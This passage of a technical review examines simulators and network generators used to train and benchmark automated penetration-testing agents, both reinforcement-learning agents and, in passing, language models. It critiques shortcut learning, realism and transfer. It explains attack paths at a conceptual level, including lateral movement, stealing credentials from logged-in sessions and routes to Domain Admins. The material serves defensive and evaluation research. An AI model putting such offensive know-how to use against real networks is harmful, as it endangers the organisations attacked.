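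The paper is inconsistent about which network the trial used. The main text and the logged command name the two-subnet scenario, which the agent had trained on, but the introduction to the log names the three-subnet scenario, which would have been new to it. The trial shows that an agent trained in the simulator completed a full attack on virtual machines at least once, but it gives no success rate and may not have tested transfer to a new topology.

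### The MySQL shortcut

In all of these scenarios, every host with sensitive data runs MySQL, as do some other hosts chosen at random. A host without MySQL therefore never holds sensitive data. MySQL has no exploit in NASimEmu, so it helps the agent only as a clue, and Janisch and colleagues included it for that purpose.

The trained agent made use of this. In the trial on virtual machines, it scanned a host, found MySQL along with three exploitable services, and attacked the host. The paper also shows a simulated attack on a subnet with several sensitive hosts, in which the agent scanned the hosts one after another and broke into those running MySQL.

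This is a reasonable guess, since databases often hold valuable records, but the generator made it true in every network. In the company from the opening example, MySQL runs on the server with the customer records. If an employee had copied the records to a workstation, an agent that had learned NASimEmu's rule would have no reason to look there. Such an agent has overfitted to the generator, on a very small scale, without memorising any network. The rule concerns what runs on a host rather than where the host is, so shuffling the addresses could not have prevented the problem.

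The transfer experiments could not expose it either, because the training and test networks differed in size and topology but shared the rule about MySQL. Relying on the rule therefore raised an agent's score on both. The rule may even explain some of the size-invariant model's advantage, since that model can learn it once and apply it to every host, whereas the fixed-input model has to learn it separately for each position in its list. This could be checked directly by generating test networks in which sensitive hosts run MySQL no more often than other hosts and measuring how far the score falls.

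The layout may have given the agent another shortcut. Janisch and colleagues suggest that, after finding nothing on the first host behind the DMZ, the agent could infer that it was probably in the user subnet, which never held sensitive data in training. A human intruder makes similar guesses, but draws on experience of many companies, whereas the agent had trained on two hand-drawn topologies.

### Known limits and later systems

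Janisch and colleagues acknowledge NASimEmu's short list of services and its simplified firewalls. Unlike NASim's, these firewalls either pass all traffic between two subnets or block all of it. This lets the agent name only its target, while the software chooses which captured machine to attack from. Dynamic scenarios also configure each host independently, so they lose the correlation between host configurations that NASim's generator provides. NASimEmu has no defender. It also has no stored passwords or other credentials for the agent to find and reuse, so it cannot produce a path like the one in the Fudan benchmark, where a wiki held the login for the code repository.

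PenGym, from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the company KDDI Research, is a framework in which agents train with real scans and exploits on an emulated network (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, *PenGym*, 2024). A journal version followed in *Computers & Security* in 2025, and AlphaGalileo's *Towards a Safe Society 5.0* reports that the team released the software as open source. PenGym builds its ranges automatically by writing a description of the network for CyRIS, a tool for creating cyber ranges, which then sets up the virtual machines.

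*Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a master's thesis by Nguyen (2024), gives the fullest comparison with simulation. Nguyen trained some agents in NASim and others in PenGym, then tested both groups on the running machines. In the smallest of three networks, the two groups did about equally well. In the middle one, the NASim-trained agents took many more steps, and their step counts varied widely. In the largest, the NASim-trained agents often failed, while the PenGym-trained agents reached the goal in every trial.

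Nguyen traced the failures to errors in how NASim modelled firewalls, scans and remote actions. After these were corrected, agents trained in the simulator matched PenGym's on the middle network and came close on the largest, where PenGym's agents still needed between 1.4 and 8 fewer steps on average. The original failures therefore came mostly from fixable errors, and much less from simulation itself. NASim's errors did no visible harm on the smallest network and became serious only on the larger ones, so one successful attack in NASimEmu was weak evidence that its simulator was realistic.

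Training on real machines was also faster than the earlier figures suggest. Nguyen reports that training on the largest network with the more complex of two learning methods took about 17,000 seconds in PenGym and 14,000 in NASim, after work to shorten both individual actions and overall training. But PenGym automated only the construction of a network, and Nguyen left an automatic generator of realistic scenarios to future work. The three test networks were ready-made NASim scenarios, and the agents trained and tested on the same ones, so the experiments don't show how the agents would perform on a new network.

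Simon and colleagues returned to generating networks within the simulator. Their version, StochNASim, creates a new network for every attack, with five to eight hosts and newly drawn operating systems, services and processes. Their best agent kept a running record of everything it had discovered, a feature NASimEmu's simulator already provided, and learned up to four times faster than agents with more complex memory. The researchers tested the agents on newly generated networks, which is clearly better than testing them on the training network.

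Those networks still varied very little in topology. Under the allocation rule, a network of five, six or seven hosts has a single user subnet and a network of eight has two, so StochNASim generates only two subnet layouts in this range. The agents' scores on new networks are therefore evidence that they can handle unfamiliar machines, but not that they can handle unfamiliar topologies. *NASimJax* (2026), a faster reimplementation of NASim, makes it practical to study how the choice of training networks affects performance on new ones.

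## NASimJax: how the choice of training networks changes performance on new ones

Every NASim network of a given size has the same links, and in NASimEmu, people draw the links. *NASimJax* generates them at random. The team behind StochNASim wrote it to run on graphics processors.

### How the generator builds a network

The user sets the number of hosts and subnets, and the generator spreads the hosts over the subnets at random. As in NASim, one subnet is the internet and another is the DMZ. The rest are internal subnets with no particular role, such as office or database.

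Each host then gets an operating system and may also get services and processes (programs that run locally and don't accept connections). The simulator records only the services and processes that an attacker can exploit, so a host with none represents a well-secured machine. The agent breaks into a host through a service and gains higher privileges there through a process. Separate density settings control how common the vulnerable services and processes are, and how likely each host is to be sensitive (one of the attacker's goals).

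After the random draws, the program checks that every subnet has at least one host with an exploitable service, and that every sensitive host has at least one exploitable service and one exploitable process. If something is missing, it adds the minimum needed, chosen at random.

Finally, the program draws each possible link between two subnets with probability t_d, the topology density. Links run one way, so subnet A may be able to reach subnet B even if B cannot reach A. The internet can communicate only with the DMZ.

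The smallest networks in the experiments have 16 hosts in seven subnets. The DMZ and the five internal subnets have 30 possible one-way links between them, which allow about a billion connection patterns. Treating the internal subnets as interchangeable still leaves at least nine million, compared with one in NASim.

The hosts are less realistic than the number of patterns might suggest. By default, NASimJax configures each host independently, so it loses the correlation between machines found in NASim, although an optional mode draws the software for a whole subnet together. The experiments had three available services and set the density of vulnerable services to 0.7. If each service is present with that probability, fewer than 3% of hosts have nothing to exploit, and the agents would almost never meet secure decoys like those on which language models wasted so many steps in the Fudan ranges.

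### When the DMZ leads nowhere

Randomly drawn links can leave the agent stuck at the entrance. In a 16-host network with t_d = 0.15, the DMZ has five chances of a link to an internal subnet, and each fails with probability 0.85. All five fail with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The same calculation for other sizes and densities in the experiments gives:

| Hosts | Internal subnets | Low density | Middle density | High density |
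|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 73% (t_d = 0.06) | 44% (0.15) | 25% (0.24) |
| 26 | 8 | 72% (0.04) | 36% (0.12) | 17% (0.20) |
| 40 | 14 | 65% (0.03) | 27% (0.09) | 10% (0.15) |

NASimJax allows unreachable subnets by design. These subnets play no part in the attack, so attacks vary in length even among networks with the same number of hosts. But an unreachable subnet may contain a sensitive host, and the attack succeeds only when the agent has full rights on all the sensitive hosts it was assigned. The repairs add vulnerabilities but no links, so they guarantee that the agent can break into any subnet it can reach, but not that it can reach all of its assigned hosts.

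*NASimJax* nevertheless calls its networks guaranteed solvable. For networks that a training method has altered after generation, it describes one further safeguard, which can move the goal to a host in the DMZ. It describes no such step for newly generated networks.

The results suggest that unreachable goals don't count there either. Agents solved close to 90% of 16-host networks on average across the test densities. At the lowest density, 73% of networks would have an isolated DMZ and about a dozen unreachable hosts, each with a 20% chance of being sensitive. Most of those networks would be impossible to solve if the agent had to take every sensitive host. "Guaranteed solvable" therefore probably means the agent can achieve every goal within its reach.

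Isolated DMZs may also be rarer than the table suggests. With 40 hosts and t_d = 0.15, independent draws would leave roughly 30 hosts reachable on average, but an earlier version of the paper gives an average of 34, so the generator may do something extra to keep networks open. This affects how to read the scores because an agent can solve a DMZ-only network without moving between subnets.

### Choosing the next training network

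Domain randomisation is the simplest way to train on many networks. Whenever an attack ends, the program generates a new network from the same settings. These settings don't depend on what the agent has learned, so many networks may be too easy or too hard for it to learn from.

Prioritised level replay keeps the useful networks and returns to them. ("Level" comes from video games.) It works like this:

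1. The program generates a new network, lets the agent attack it and estimates the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. Nobody knows the best achievable score, so one version of the estimate uses the agent's highest score on that network so far.
2. It stores networks with high regret, up to a limit of 10,000.
3. Once the store is half full, the program chooses at random between generating another new network and replaying a stored one.
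4. When it replays, it favours networks with high regret and those it has not used for a while.

In a variant called robust prioritised level replay, the agent learns only from replayed networks, and the program uses new ones only to estimate regret. ACCEL also makes small random changes to networks the agent has replayed and keeps each changed network if its regret is high, so harder networks can develop gradually from ones the agent can nearly handle.

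All the replay methods need scores that are comparable across networks. A network with six sensitive hosts offers more reward than one with two, so raw regret would favour large networks whether or not the agent could learn more from them. The researchers therefore divided each reward by the maximum available in that network.

### Sparse and dense training networks

The experiment used networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts, with five topology densities for each size. The researchers trained separate agents at a low, a middle and a high density, and repeated the training with five seeds. They then tested every agent on 50 held-out networks at each of the five densities, four of which the agent had not trained on. The other settings stayed the same, so the effect of density is easier to isolate than in NASimEmu's transfer tests, where size and topology changed together.

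The experiments in the latest version of *NASimJax* comprised 437 training runs, which required a fast simulator. They took about 19 days of computing in total, and the search for good training settings took nearly three times as long. The latest version reports up to 80 times NASim's throughput. The earlier version reported up to 100 times, with a peak of 1.6 million steps per second on one graphics card in a run of 100 million steps, including the time the agent spent learning. In runs of 10 million steps, it was only about 20 times as fast as NASim because compiling the program took up much of the time.

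With 16 hosts, the density of the training networks made little difference. With 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on sparse networks did best overall, and the researchers report that this held even on test networks denser than any the agents had trained on.

Training on dense networks (t_d = 0.2) hurt domain randomisation most. On 26-host networks, it then solved only about 29% of the test networks with one type of agent and 19% with another. The replay methods stayed above 90% when the agent had a memory, meaning that its neural network carried information from one step to the next. On 40-host networks, the replay methods scored lower too.

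The researchers attribute the advantage of sparse training to an accidental curriculum. The agent gains 50 points for taking a sensitive host and one for discovering a host, but loses one point for each scan and three for each exploit. In a sparse network the attack is often short, so an inexperienced agent can complete it by chance and learn from it. Some sparse networks still have long attack paths, on which the agent can practise later. Replay creates a similar progression deliberately, which would explain why it handles dense training better.

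This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of size. Lowering t_d removes links and also reduces the number of hosts the agent can reach, so a sparse 26-host network is often much smaller in practice. An experiment that held the number of reachable hosts constant and varied only the links between them could test whether the pattern of links itself matters.

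If the draws work as described, about 40% of the 26-host test networks, averaged over the five densities, have an isolated DMZ. An agent that could attack only the DMZ should solve nearly all of these. Domain randomisation's scores of 29% and 19% would then mean that the densely trained agents failed on many of the easiest networks, not just on long attacks. Alternatively, the generator may produce fewer isolated DMZs than the formula predicts. Separate scores for each number of reachable subnets would show which explanation is right and how much lateral movement the best agents managed.

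### The agent's design and the training method

How well a training method works also depends on the agent. Each host adds 16 possible actions, so an agent facing 40 hosts has 640 to choose from. The earlier version of *NASimJax* also tested a two-stage agent, which first picked a host and then picked an action for it. On networks with the same density as those it was trained on, this agent solved 82% of 26-host networks, while an agent that chose from a single list solved 66%. With 40 hosts, the figures were 42% and 14%.

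Yet the same two-stage agent solved nothing when the researchers combined it with ordinary prioritised level replay on the densest 40-host networks. They traced the failure to the replay method, which replaced new networks at fixed intervals, before the agent could finish such long attacks, so the agent saw almost nothing but failures. The agent also could not tell from a failed attack whether it had picked the wrong host or the wrong action. Mistakes in one choice therefore made the other harder to learn, and the store never filled with networks worth replaying.

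The robust variant worked well with the same agent because it learns only from replays and ignores failures on new networks. The single-list agent also did well with ordinary replay. Testing only one type of agent could therefore have produced a quite different ranking of the training methods.

### How far the results reach

In the earlier version, the program gave agents help that a real intruder lacks. It removed every exploit that did not match the target host's software, apparently even if the agent had not scanned the host. The agent could then expect any remaining exploit to suit the target, so its score depended mostly on finding a way through the network and much less on finding weaknesses.

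The test networks also differed from the training networks in only one respect. Both had the same total number of hosts, the same three services, three processes and two operating systems, and the same repairs. In both, every subnet an agent could reach contained something it could exploit. The tests could not detect overfitting to this pattern, just as NASimEmu's tests could not detect reliance on MySQL.

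Simulated attacks also leave out much of how intruders move through a company's network. *ADPT-Sim*, a thesis that extends the simulator, adds user accounts, stolen credentials and login sessions, modelled on Microsoft's Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage accounts. An agent can then enter a machine by logging in instead of exploiting a flaw, much as it can with the company wiki in the Fudan range.

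The agents in *NASimJax* are small neural networks, with layers of at most 512 units, and they learn to attack only from the simulator. A language model already has knowledge of hacking from its training data, so it may not need easy networks to get started. The researchers tested neither language models nor transfer to virtual machines or real networks, so the advantage of sparse training has been shown only for small agents trained from scratch. Two test sets with the same number of hosts can differ greatly in difficulty, so a benchmark for any kind of agent should report how many hosts the attacker can reach.

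### Defenders trained on generated networks

A defender trained on only one network has the same problem as an attacker trained that way. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, from June 2025, researchers at Siemens trained defenders in CybORG, a simulator in which attackers and defenders act on the same network. They started with a standard competition scenario with 13 hosts in three subnets, one each for user machines, enterprise servers and operational systems. Scores are penalties, so closer to zero is better.

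The leading specialist defender for this scenario scored −13 against one scripted attacker and −16 against another. When the researchers shuffled the order of the hosts in its input without changing the network, its scores fell to −699 and −521. The new defender takes in the network as a graph, a set of points and connections with no order, so shuffling could not affect it. It scored −42 and −20 either way, which was worse than the specialist with the original order but far better after the shuffle.

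To vary the training networks, the researchers randomized their sizes and subnet types. The generator's published steps don't randomize which subnets can communicate, so the networks seem to vary more in size and composition than in how they are linked. The researchers compared three defender designs, each trained for two million steps. The simplest learned to represent networks and defend them at the same time. The most successful first learned to represent networks, using a more powerful graph model, then learned to defend them.

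| Topologies in training | Simplest defender | Most successful defender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −36 | −34 |
| 32 | −79 | −54 |
| 64 | −394 | −29 |
| 128 | −431 | −48 |
| 256 | −813 | −132 |
| 1,024 | −876 | −178 |

These scores appear to come from the same topologies the defenders trained on, so they measure how many networks one defender can learn, not how well it handles new ones. The decline at the bottom of the table may also reflect a lack of practice. Two million steps amount to about 20,000 simulated attacks, which is 5,000 per topology with four topologies but only about 20 with 1,024. The last two rows are also less certain because the researchers tested on just 50 attacks rather than 1,000. With 1,024 topologies, that left at least 95% of them untested.

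The study also tested defenders on 50 newly drawn topologies after training on 32. The best score was −18, from the remaining design, which uses the powerful graph model but learns both tasks together. Versions of the simplest design scored between −62 and −215. The −18 may not show that a defender can handle new networks from the same generator, because the same design scored −98 in the main experiment with 32 topologies, and a defender should not do five times better on unfamiliar networks than on familiar ones. The two sets of topologies may have differed greatly in difficulty. If so, the scores are little help in measuring how unfamiliarity affects performance. Testing one trained defender on both sets, with matching numbers of hosts and subnets, would give a fairer comparison.

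In another test, the researchers changed the topology halfway through the attack. The specialist's score dropped to about −2.8 per step, close to the minimum of −3. The simplest of the new defenders, trained on eight topologies, fell from −0.7 just before the change to −1.2 by the end. However, the new topology was one of those eight, so the defender only had to recognise a familiar network in time. A second specialist, trained for the new topology and switched in at the right moment, reached −0.6. The general defender avoids the need to detect the change and switch specialists, but the researchers estimate that it needs three to ten times as much training to match leading specialists.

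## Generators fitted to data from real organisations

High scores on NASimEmu's and NASimJax's held-out networks are weak evidence that an agent could attack a real company, because those networks shared most of their rules with the training networks. The evidence would be stronger if the generated networks resembled real ones. Several generators aim for this by using data from real organisations, such as internet scans, login records or a university's directory of accounts.

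### Three standards of realism

Structural likeness is the easiest property to check. It means that the generated network matches the real one on counts and distributions, such as the number of subnets, the number of links per machine and how often each program occurs. An organisation can release statistics like these without revealing much about its defences.

A generated network resembles a real one in its attack paths if an intruder would have similar routes through both. Researchers can compare the share of starting points from which the intruder can reach the goal, the length of the routes, and the number of machines that nearly every route passes through. The comparison requires a full map of the real network, including its configuration mistakes, which few organisations want to publish.

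A benchmark mostly needs agents that do well on the generated networks to also do well on real ones. The scores don't have to be equal. If every agent scores 20 points higher on the generated networks, the benchmark still ranks the agents correctly. To check this, researchers have to run several agents on both kinds of network, so they need permission to attack a real network or an accurate copy of one.

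Research on other kinds of network also treats realism and diversity as separate requirements. In *Generating realistic scaled complex networks*, Staudt, Hamann and colleagues (2016) judge a replica of a real network by a range of structural measures and by whether standard algorithms take about as long to process it as the original. They reject any single realism score because users care about different properties. They also want a generator to produce diverse networks, and researchers can measure that diversity without real data.

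### Equal link counts, different attack paths

Two networks can match on one statistic and still have very different attack paths. Suppose an intruder on a web server wants to reach a records server. Both networks below have six machines and five one-way links.

| Machine | Can reach in network A | Can reach in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | file server | file server |
| File server | records server | workstation 2 |
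| Workstation 1 | workstation 2 | records server |
| Workstation 2 | workstation 3 | workstation 3 |
| Workstation 3 | workstation 1 | workstation 1 |
| Records server | nothing | nothing |

Every machine has the same number of incoming and outgoing links in both networks. In network A, the intruder breaks into the file server and then the records server. In network B, the intruder has to break into the file server and all three workstations before the records server, which makes five break-ins instead of two. If each exploit works 60% of the time and the intruder gets one try at each, it succeeds in 36% of attacks on network A and 8% of attacks on network B.

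The only difference is that the file server and workstation 1 have exchanged targets. Staudt and colleagues' generator, ReCoN, makes such swaps on purpose. It finds groups of closely linked nodes in a real network, then shuffles the links inside and between the groups, making about ten swaps per link. Each node keeps its number of links, but the replica no longer reveals which nodes were linked in the original. This is useful for sharing confidential data but risky for a security test, because the shuffling can lengthen, shorten or remove the attack paths being tested.

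### Software frequencies from internet scans

Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment extended Microsoft's CyberBattleSim into C-CyberBattleSim in 2025. Its generator fills simulated networks with software that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, has found in use. According to *Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026), this produces networks that "more closely resemble real-world infrastructures".

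By default, the program searches Shodan for devices anywhere in the world that have a known vulnerability. C-CyberBattleSim's *Data Scraping* describes the resulting database, dated 18 November 2024. It covers 172 versions of the 50 most vulnerable services, with up to five versions per service. The program then looks up each version in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws. These lookups yielded 829 vulnerabilities.

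When the generator equips a machine, it considers only software that suits the type of device, so a Linux server never gets Microsoft Outlook. Among the remaining versions, it picks at random with weights that depend on how many devices Shodan counted. By default, C-CyberBattleSim gives version *i* the weight

w_i = 1 + log(device count_i)

The logarithm flattens the real frequencies almost completely. With natural logarithms, a version found on a million devices has a weight of 14.8 and one found on a thousand devices has a weight of 7.9. The first is a thousand times as common on the internet but less than twice as common in the generated networks. This gives an agent more practice with rare software, which is sensible for training, but the networks don't reproduce even the one distribution that the generator takes from real data.

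Shodan confirms 38 vulnerabilities by sending a test request, but it infers another 8,199 from the software version a device announces. Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, checked 20 of the inferred vulnerabilities and found that about 95% of Shodan's detections of them were false positives, though they don't claim that the 20 represent all 8,199. One known cause is that suppliers often repair an old version without changing its number. C-CyberBattleSim also infers vulnerabilities from software versions, which it looks up in the national database, so its simulated machines probably have more exploitable flaws than the devices they represent.

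A larger limitation is that a scan from outside can't show how a company's machines connect to one another. In the four-subnet company from the opening example, Shodan could find only the WordPress server, because the file server, workstations and records server accept no connections from the internet. Nor could it show that the web server can reach the file server. Shodan's totals also combine devices from many owners, so they don't show which programs occur together in one organisation. The list of services includes internet cameras and several models of ZTE and DrayTek router, which may be common online but are a poor guide to what runs inside an office network.

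C-CyberBattleSim therefore generates its links from ranges that the user sets for the firewall rules and for the chance that a captured machine reveals its neighbours, which is 20% to 80% in the sample settings. The project's privacy note describes the topologies as "purely fictitious". The generator also reserves its most complex networks for testing, which is a good test of whether agents can handle harder networks than they trained on. It doesn't test score agreement, because the harder networks are also fictitious.

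### Assumed layouts in CyGym and AutoPT-Sim

Other generators are based on a general idea of what networks look like. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) uses the Barabási–Albert model, which adds machines one at a time and tends to link each new one to machines that already have many links. The probability that an existing machine with *k* links receives the new link is *k* divided by the sum of all machines' link counts. If one server has links to four workstations and there are no other links, the sum is eight, so the next machine has a 50% chance of linking to the server. Repeating this produces a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links and most machines have few.

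Lanier and Vorobeychik argue that many real networks are scale-free and that the hubs mirror the uneven, hierarchical structure of enterprise networks. Companies do have hubs, such as file servers and login servers. But an administrator makes a machine a hub because of its role and usually puts a firewall around it, whereas in the model a node becomes a hub mostly because it was added early. The model also has few settings for matching a real company, and when Staudt and colleagues fitted it to real networks, they could set only the number of nodes and the average number of links per node. Users who have a real organisation's network in a file can load it into CyGym instead, which avoids the scale-free assumption.

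*A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoPT-Sim, which offers three network layouts. The first has a DMZ, a general business area and a sensitive area, much like NASim's. Both come from earlier work by Sarraute and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues refined after consulting security professionals. The second layout is a plain tree, and the third is a fat tree, a standard design for data centres. In a fat tree of four-port switches, four core switches connect four groups of four switches each, and the network serves 16 machines.

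A fat tree is a real cabling design that gives every machine a fast connection to every other. It doesn't show which connections the firewalls would allow, which is what mainly matters to an intruder. AutoPT-Sim also makes every link two-way, to reflect how freely attackers move inside a network. In the company from the opening example, the DMZ can send files to the service subnet, but the service subnet can't open connections to the DMZ. Making every link two-way would add routes that the administrator had closed.

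Unlike C-CyberBattleSim's separate draws, AutoPT-Sim reproduces the similarity between machines on the same local network. It also varies which flaws their users have patched. These patterns also come from expert advice. For the chance that an exploit works, the generator uses published scores for more than 500 vulnerabilities, including one that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. That likelihood differs from the chance of success, because attackers may rarely use an exploit for an obscure program even if it works every time.

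Wang and colleagues also reviewed 65 publications on automated penetration testing and classified 55 of them as simulating authentic attributes. "Authentic" here means that the machines have realistic properties such as services and vulnerabilities, not that anyone compared the network with a real one. Expert advice and standard designs can still rule out absurd networks, which is why MHBench relies on vendors' reference designs. But a reference design shows how a network should look when it is new, and intruders often depend on exceptions that people add later.

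The generator in Adewunmi's *TIE Grammar* builds a network by applying rules about which types of device connect to which. The probabilities of those rules come from a dataset recorded at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. This is closer to a fitted topology than anything in C-CyberBattleSim or CyGym. But the probabilities describe one link at a time, and networks A and B above show how much a longer route can change when the numbers of links stay the same.

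### Graphs of accounts and permissions

Researchers have compared generated and real networks in much more detail for the accounts and permissions in Microsoft's Active Directory. According to Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies use it. Security staff can export its contents as a graph in which the nodes are accounts, computers and groups. Three kinds of link appear in most of the research:

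- An account or group can belong to a group and have that group's rights.
- An account or group can have administrator rights on a computer.
- A computer can have an account logged in to it, which lets an intruder on that computer steal the account's credentials from memory.

An intruder can combine these links. For example, if a stolen account has administrator rights on a computer where a second account is logged in, the intruder can take over the computer, steal the second account and use its rights to go further. The usual goal is Domain Admins, a group with full control over the directory.

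The graph covers a different layer from the subnets and firewalls in NASim. It shows whether an account may log in to the records server, but not whether the firewall would allow the connection. A realistic network needs both layers, and a generator that reproduces one well won't necessarily reproduce the other.

DBCreator is an early generator of such graphs and needs little more than the number of computers as input. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022) gives the sizes of three DBCreator graphs, the largest of which has 2,000 computers, 5,997 nodes and 18,795 links, or about 3.1 links per node. Adsimulator is a later program with more settings, including the number of users, computers and organisational units. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) reports that both programs assign permissions largely at random.

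Nguyen and colleagues built ADSynth from Microsoft's guidelines for organising a directory. The guidelines divide it into tiers. Tier 0 holds the accounts and machines that control everything, Tier 1 holds the company's servers, and ordinary users and workstations come below. ADSynth generates a directory in this order:

1. It creates the tiers and divides them by department and location, then fills them with users, computers and groups.
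2. It gives administrators rights over machines and accounts in their own tier and the tiers below.
3. It logs users in to computers in their own tier or above, so that no privileged password ends up on a low-tier machine.
4. It adds mistakes. Some privileged users log in to low-tier computers, and some ordinary users get rights over computers in a higher tier.

Without the mistakes that ADSynth adds, an intruder who starts in a low tier cannot reach a higher one. Two settings control the number of mistakes, each as a percentage of the number of users. With 30,000 users and a setting of 0.1%, for example, ADSynth would add 30 wrong logins. It picks the users and computers for each mistake independently. Real mistakes may be more clustered, for instance if one administrator configures a whole department the same wrong way.

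ADSynth is also fast. It generated a graph of 100,000 nodes in 21 seconds, while Adsimulator took 31 minutes and DBCreator could not produce one that large.

### ADSynth compared with one university

Nguyen and colleagues compared their graphs with a university's real directory, which has about 100,000 nodes and 1.2 million links. The table shows ADSynth's result for the setting with few mistakes, which they call secure.

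| Measure | University | ADSynth, secure setting | Older generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.00008 | 0.00012 | higher |
| Most logins for any one user | about 20 | about 20 | lower than ADSynth's vulnerable setting |
| Logins of the 30 busiest users | many below 2 | all above 17 | not compared |
| Ordinary users with a path to Domain Admins | close to ADSynth | 0.02% | not matched |
| Shortest paths through the busiest node | similar to ADSynth | over 80% | 20–40% |
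| Links to remove, according to GoodHound | similar to ADSynth | 29 | about 600 (Adsimulator) |

Density is the number of links, |E|, divided by the number of possible links, |V| × (|V| − 1), where |V| is the number of nodes. ADSynth's density is 50% higher than the university's. However, 1.2 million links among 100,000 nodes would give a density of 0.00012, the same as ADSynth's, so the sizes are probably rounded and the real gap is uncertain. Density is also a poor way to compare graphs of different sizes. DBCreator's graph of 2,000 computers has a density of 0.00052, more than six times the university's, but far fewer links per node.

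ADSynth can match the maximum number of computers a user logs in to without matching how logins are distributed across users. It has a setting for this maximum, so reaching about 20 only required choosing the right value. For each user, it then draws a number between zero and the maximum, with every number equally likely. If the maximum were 20 for everyone, the average would be 10. At the university, most people use one or two computers, teaching staff may use three or four, and only a few people use ten or more. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and plan to correct it.

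The attack paths match better. Only about 0.02% of ordinary users have a path to Domain Admins, and more than 80% of the shortest paths pass through a single node. ADSynth's settings for mistakes strongly influence the first figure, so that match mainly shows that ADSynth can generate a network as secure as this university's. No setting directly controls the second figure, so its match is better evidence that the generated paths have a realistic shape. But 0.02% of the university's roughly 30,000 users is about six people. With so few starting points, it would not be surprising if most paths shared a node, and a few more mistakes could change the result noticeably.

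Nguyen and colleagues also ran existing defence programs on the graphs, which is the closest these comparisons come to measuring score agreement. GoodHound recommends which links to remove so that an intruder has no shortest path left. It needed to remove about 600 links in the Adsimulator graph but only 29 in the ADSynth graph, which was close to the number for the university's graph. Another program needed about eight cuts in the Adsimulator graph and at most two in the ADSynth graph, again close to the university's result. A third program worked on the Adsimulator graph but stopped with an error on the other two. Testing these programs only on Adsimulator graphs would therefore have given a wrong picture of how they behave on this university's directory.

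These results depend partly on the same features as the attack paths. If most paths share a node, any sensible program will need few cuts, so the agreement between programs is weaker evidence than it seems. The programs also plan a defence from a complete map of the directory, whereas an attacking agent has to discover the map as it goes. Whether two graphs need the same defence may therefore not predict whether an agent will do equally well on both.

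### A graph tuned to a university

Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2023), in *Catch Me if You Can*, adjusted Adsimulator's settings to imitate a university's directory. The full-size graph has 137,207 nodes and 1,410,679 links, about 10 per node. They also made a version at a tenth of the size.

They used these graphs to decide where a defender should place honeypots, decoy computers that stop any intruder who enters one. In each trial, they drew 50 starting points at random from those with a path to Domain Admins, and the defender placed ten honeypots. One kind of attacker can't see honeypots and picks one of the shortest paths at random, while the other can see them and takes any route that avoids them. The table gives each kind's success rates against the best placement the researchers' method found for that kind.

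| Graph | Attacker cannot see honeypots | Attacker can see honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| DBCreator, 2,000 computers | 23% | 35% |
| DBCreator, 4,000 computers | 28% | 53% |
| Adsimulator, ten times default size | 14% | 61% |
| Adsimulator, university at one-tenth size | 55% | 98% |
| Adsimulator, university at full size | 60% | 100% |

Ten honeypots cut off about two thirds of the starting points on the smaller DBCreator graph, even against an attacker who could see them, but none on the full-size university graph. Size explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. At DBCreator's usual three nodes per computer, the graph with 4,000 computers has about 12,000 nodes, and the university graph at one-tenth size should have nearly 14,000, yet the success rates on these two are 53% and 98%. The settings also matter as much as the choice of program, since Adsimulator produced both the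 61% and the 98%.

In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, a real university's directory had strong choke points, and a couple of cuts removed its shortest paths. The tuned graph seems to lack such choke points, because ten honeypots left 60% of its shortest paths open. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one involved cutting links and the other placing honeypots only on computers, and the two universities may not be the same. Still, the contrast suggests that a generator tuned to an organisation's size and composition can produce attack paths quite unlike the organisation's own, so the honeypot result may not hold for real universities.

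### Logins over time

Logins are especially hard to imitate because they change all day. In one experiment, Ngo and colleagues switched each possible login on or off at random, with equal probability. By their count, a snapshot could contain about 36,000 logins, one for each pairing of the graph's 72 users and 500 computers. With half of those pairs active, the average user would be logged in to about 250 computers at once. The researchers attribute the attackers' high success rates in this experiment to the large number of logins.

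They then examined 102 days of login records from a real organisation with 270 users and 338 computers. The records contain 14,249 sessions but only 1,015 distinct ones, apparently meaning distinct pairs of user and computer. That is about 1% of the possible pairs, or an average of fewer than four computers per user. The logins were also far from independent. They were concentrated in working hours, often lasted about eight hours, and many tended to start and stop together.

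Timing can create attack paths that no single snapshot contains. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, 2024) models an intruder who takes over a computer and waits until a more useful account logs in. Suppose an administrator uses a shared computer only on Fridays, and the intruder can enter it only on Mondays, through an employee who uses it that day. A map made on either day would show only half of the path. A generator that matched such a map perfectly would miss the path, and an agent with a two-hour limit, as in the Fudan benchmark, could not wait long enough to use it.

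### From one organisation to many

One university is also a small sample. Ngo's thesis cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to Tier 0, compared with the 0.02% who could reach Domain Admins in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. Tier 0 includes more than Domain Admins, but that is unlikely to explain all of the 3,500-fold difference. A generator that matches this university may therefore produce directories far too secure to represent the organisations in the survey. ADSynth can also produce much more vulnerable directories, but nobody can choose the right settings without data from more organisations.

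The results also depend on which links researchers count. BloodHound, the standard program for mapping these graphs, covered a limited set of relationships when it appeared in 2016. Its developer, SpecterOps (2025), reports that it now also covers the system that issues digital certificates, attacks that relay a login to another machine, and paths between a company's own directory and Microsoft's cloud. The honeypot experiments used only group membership, administrator rights and logins. A generated graph could match a real one on all three and still leave out many of the routes an intruder would use today.

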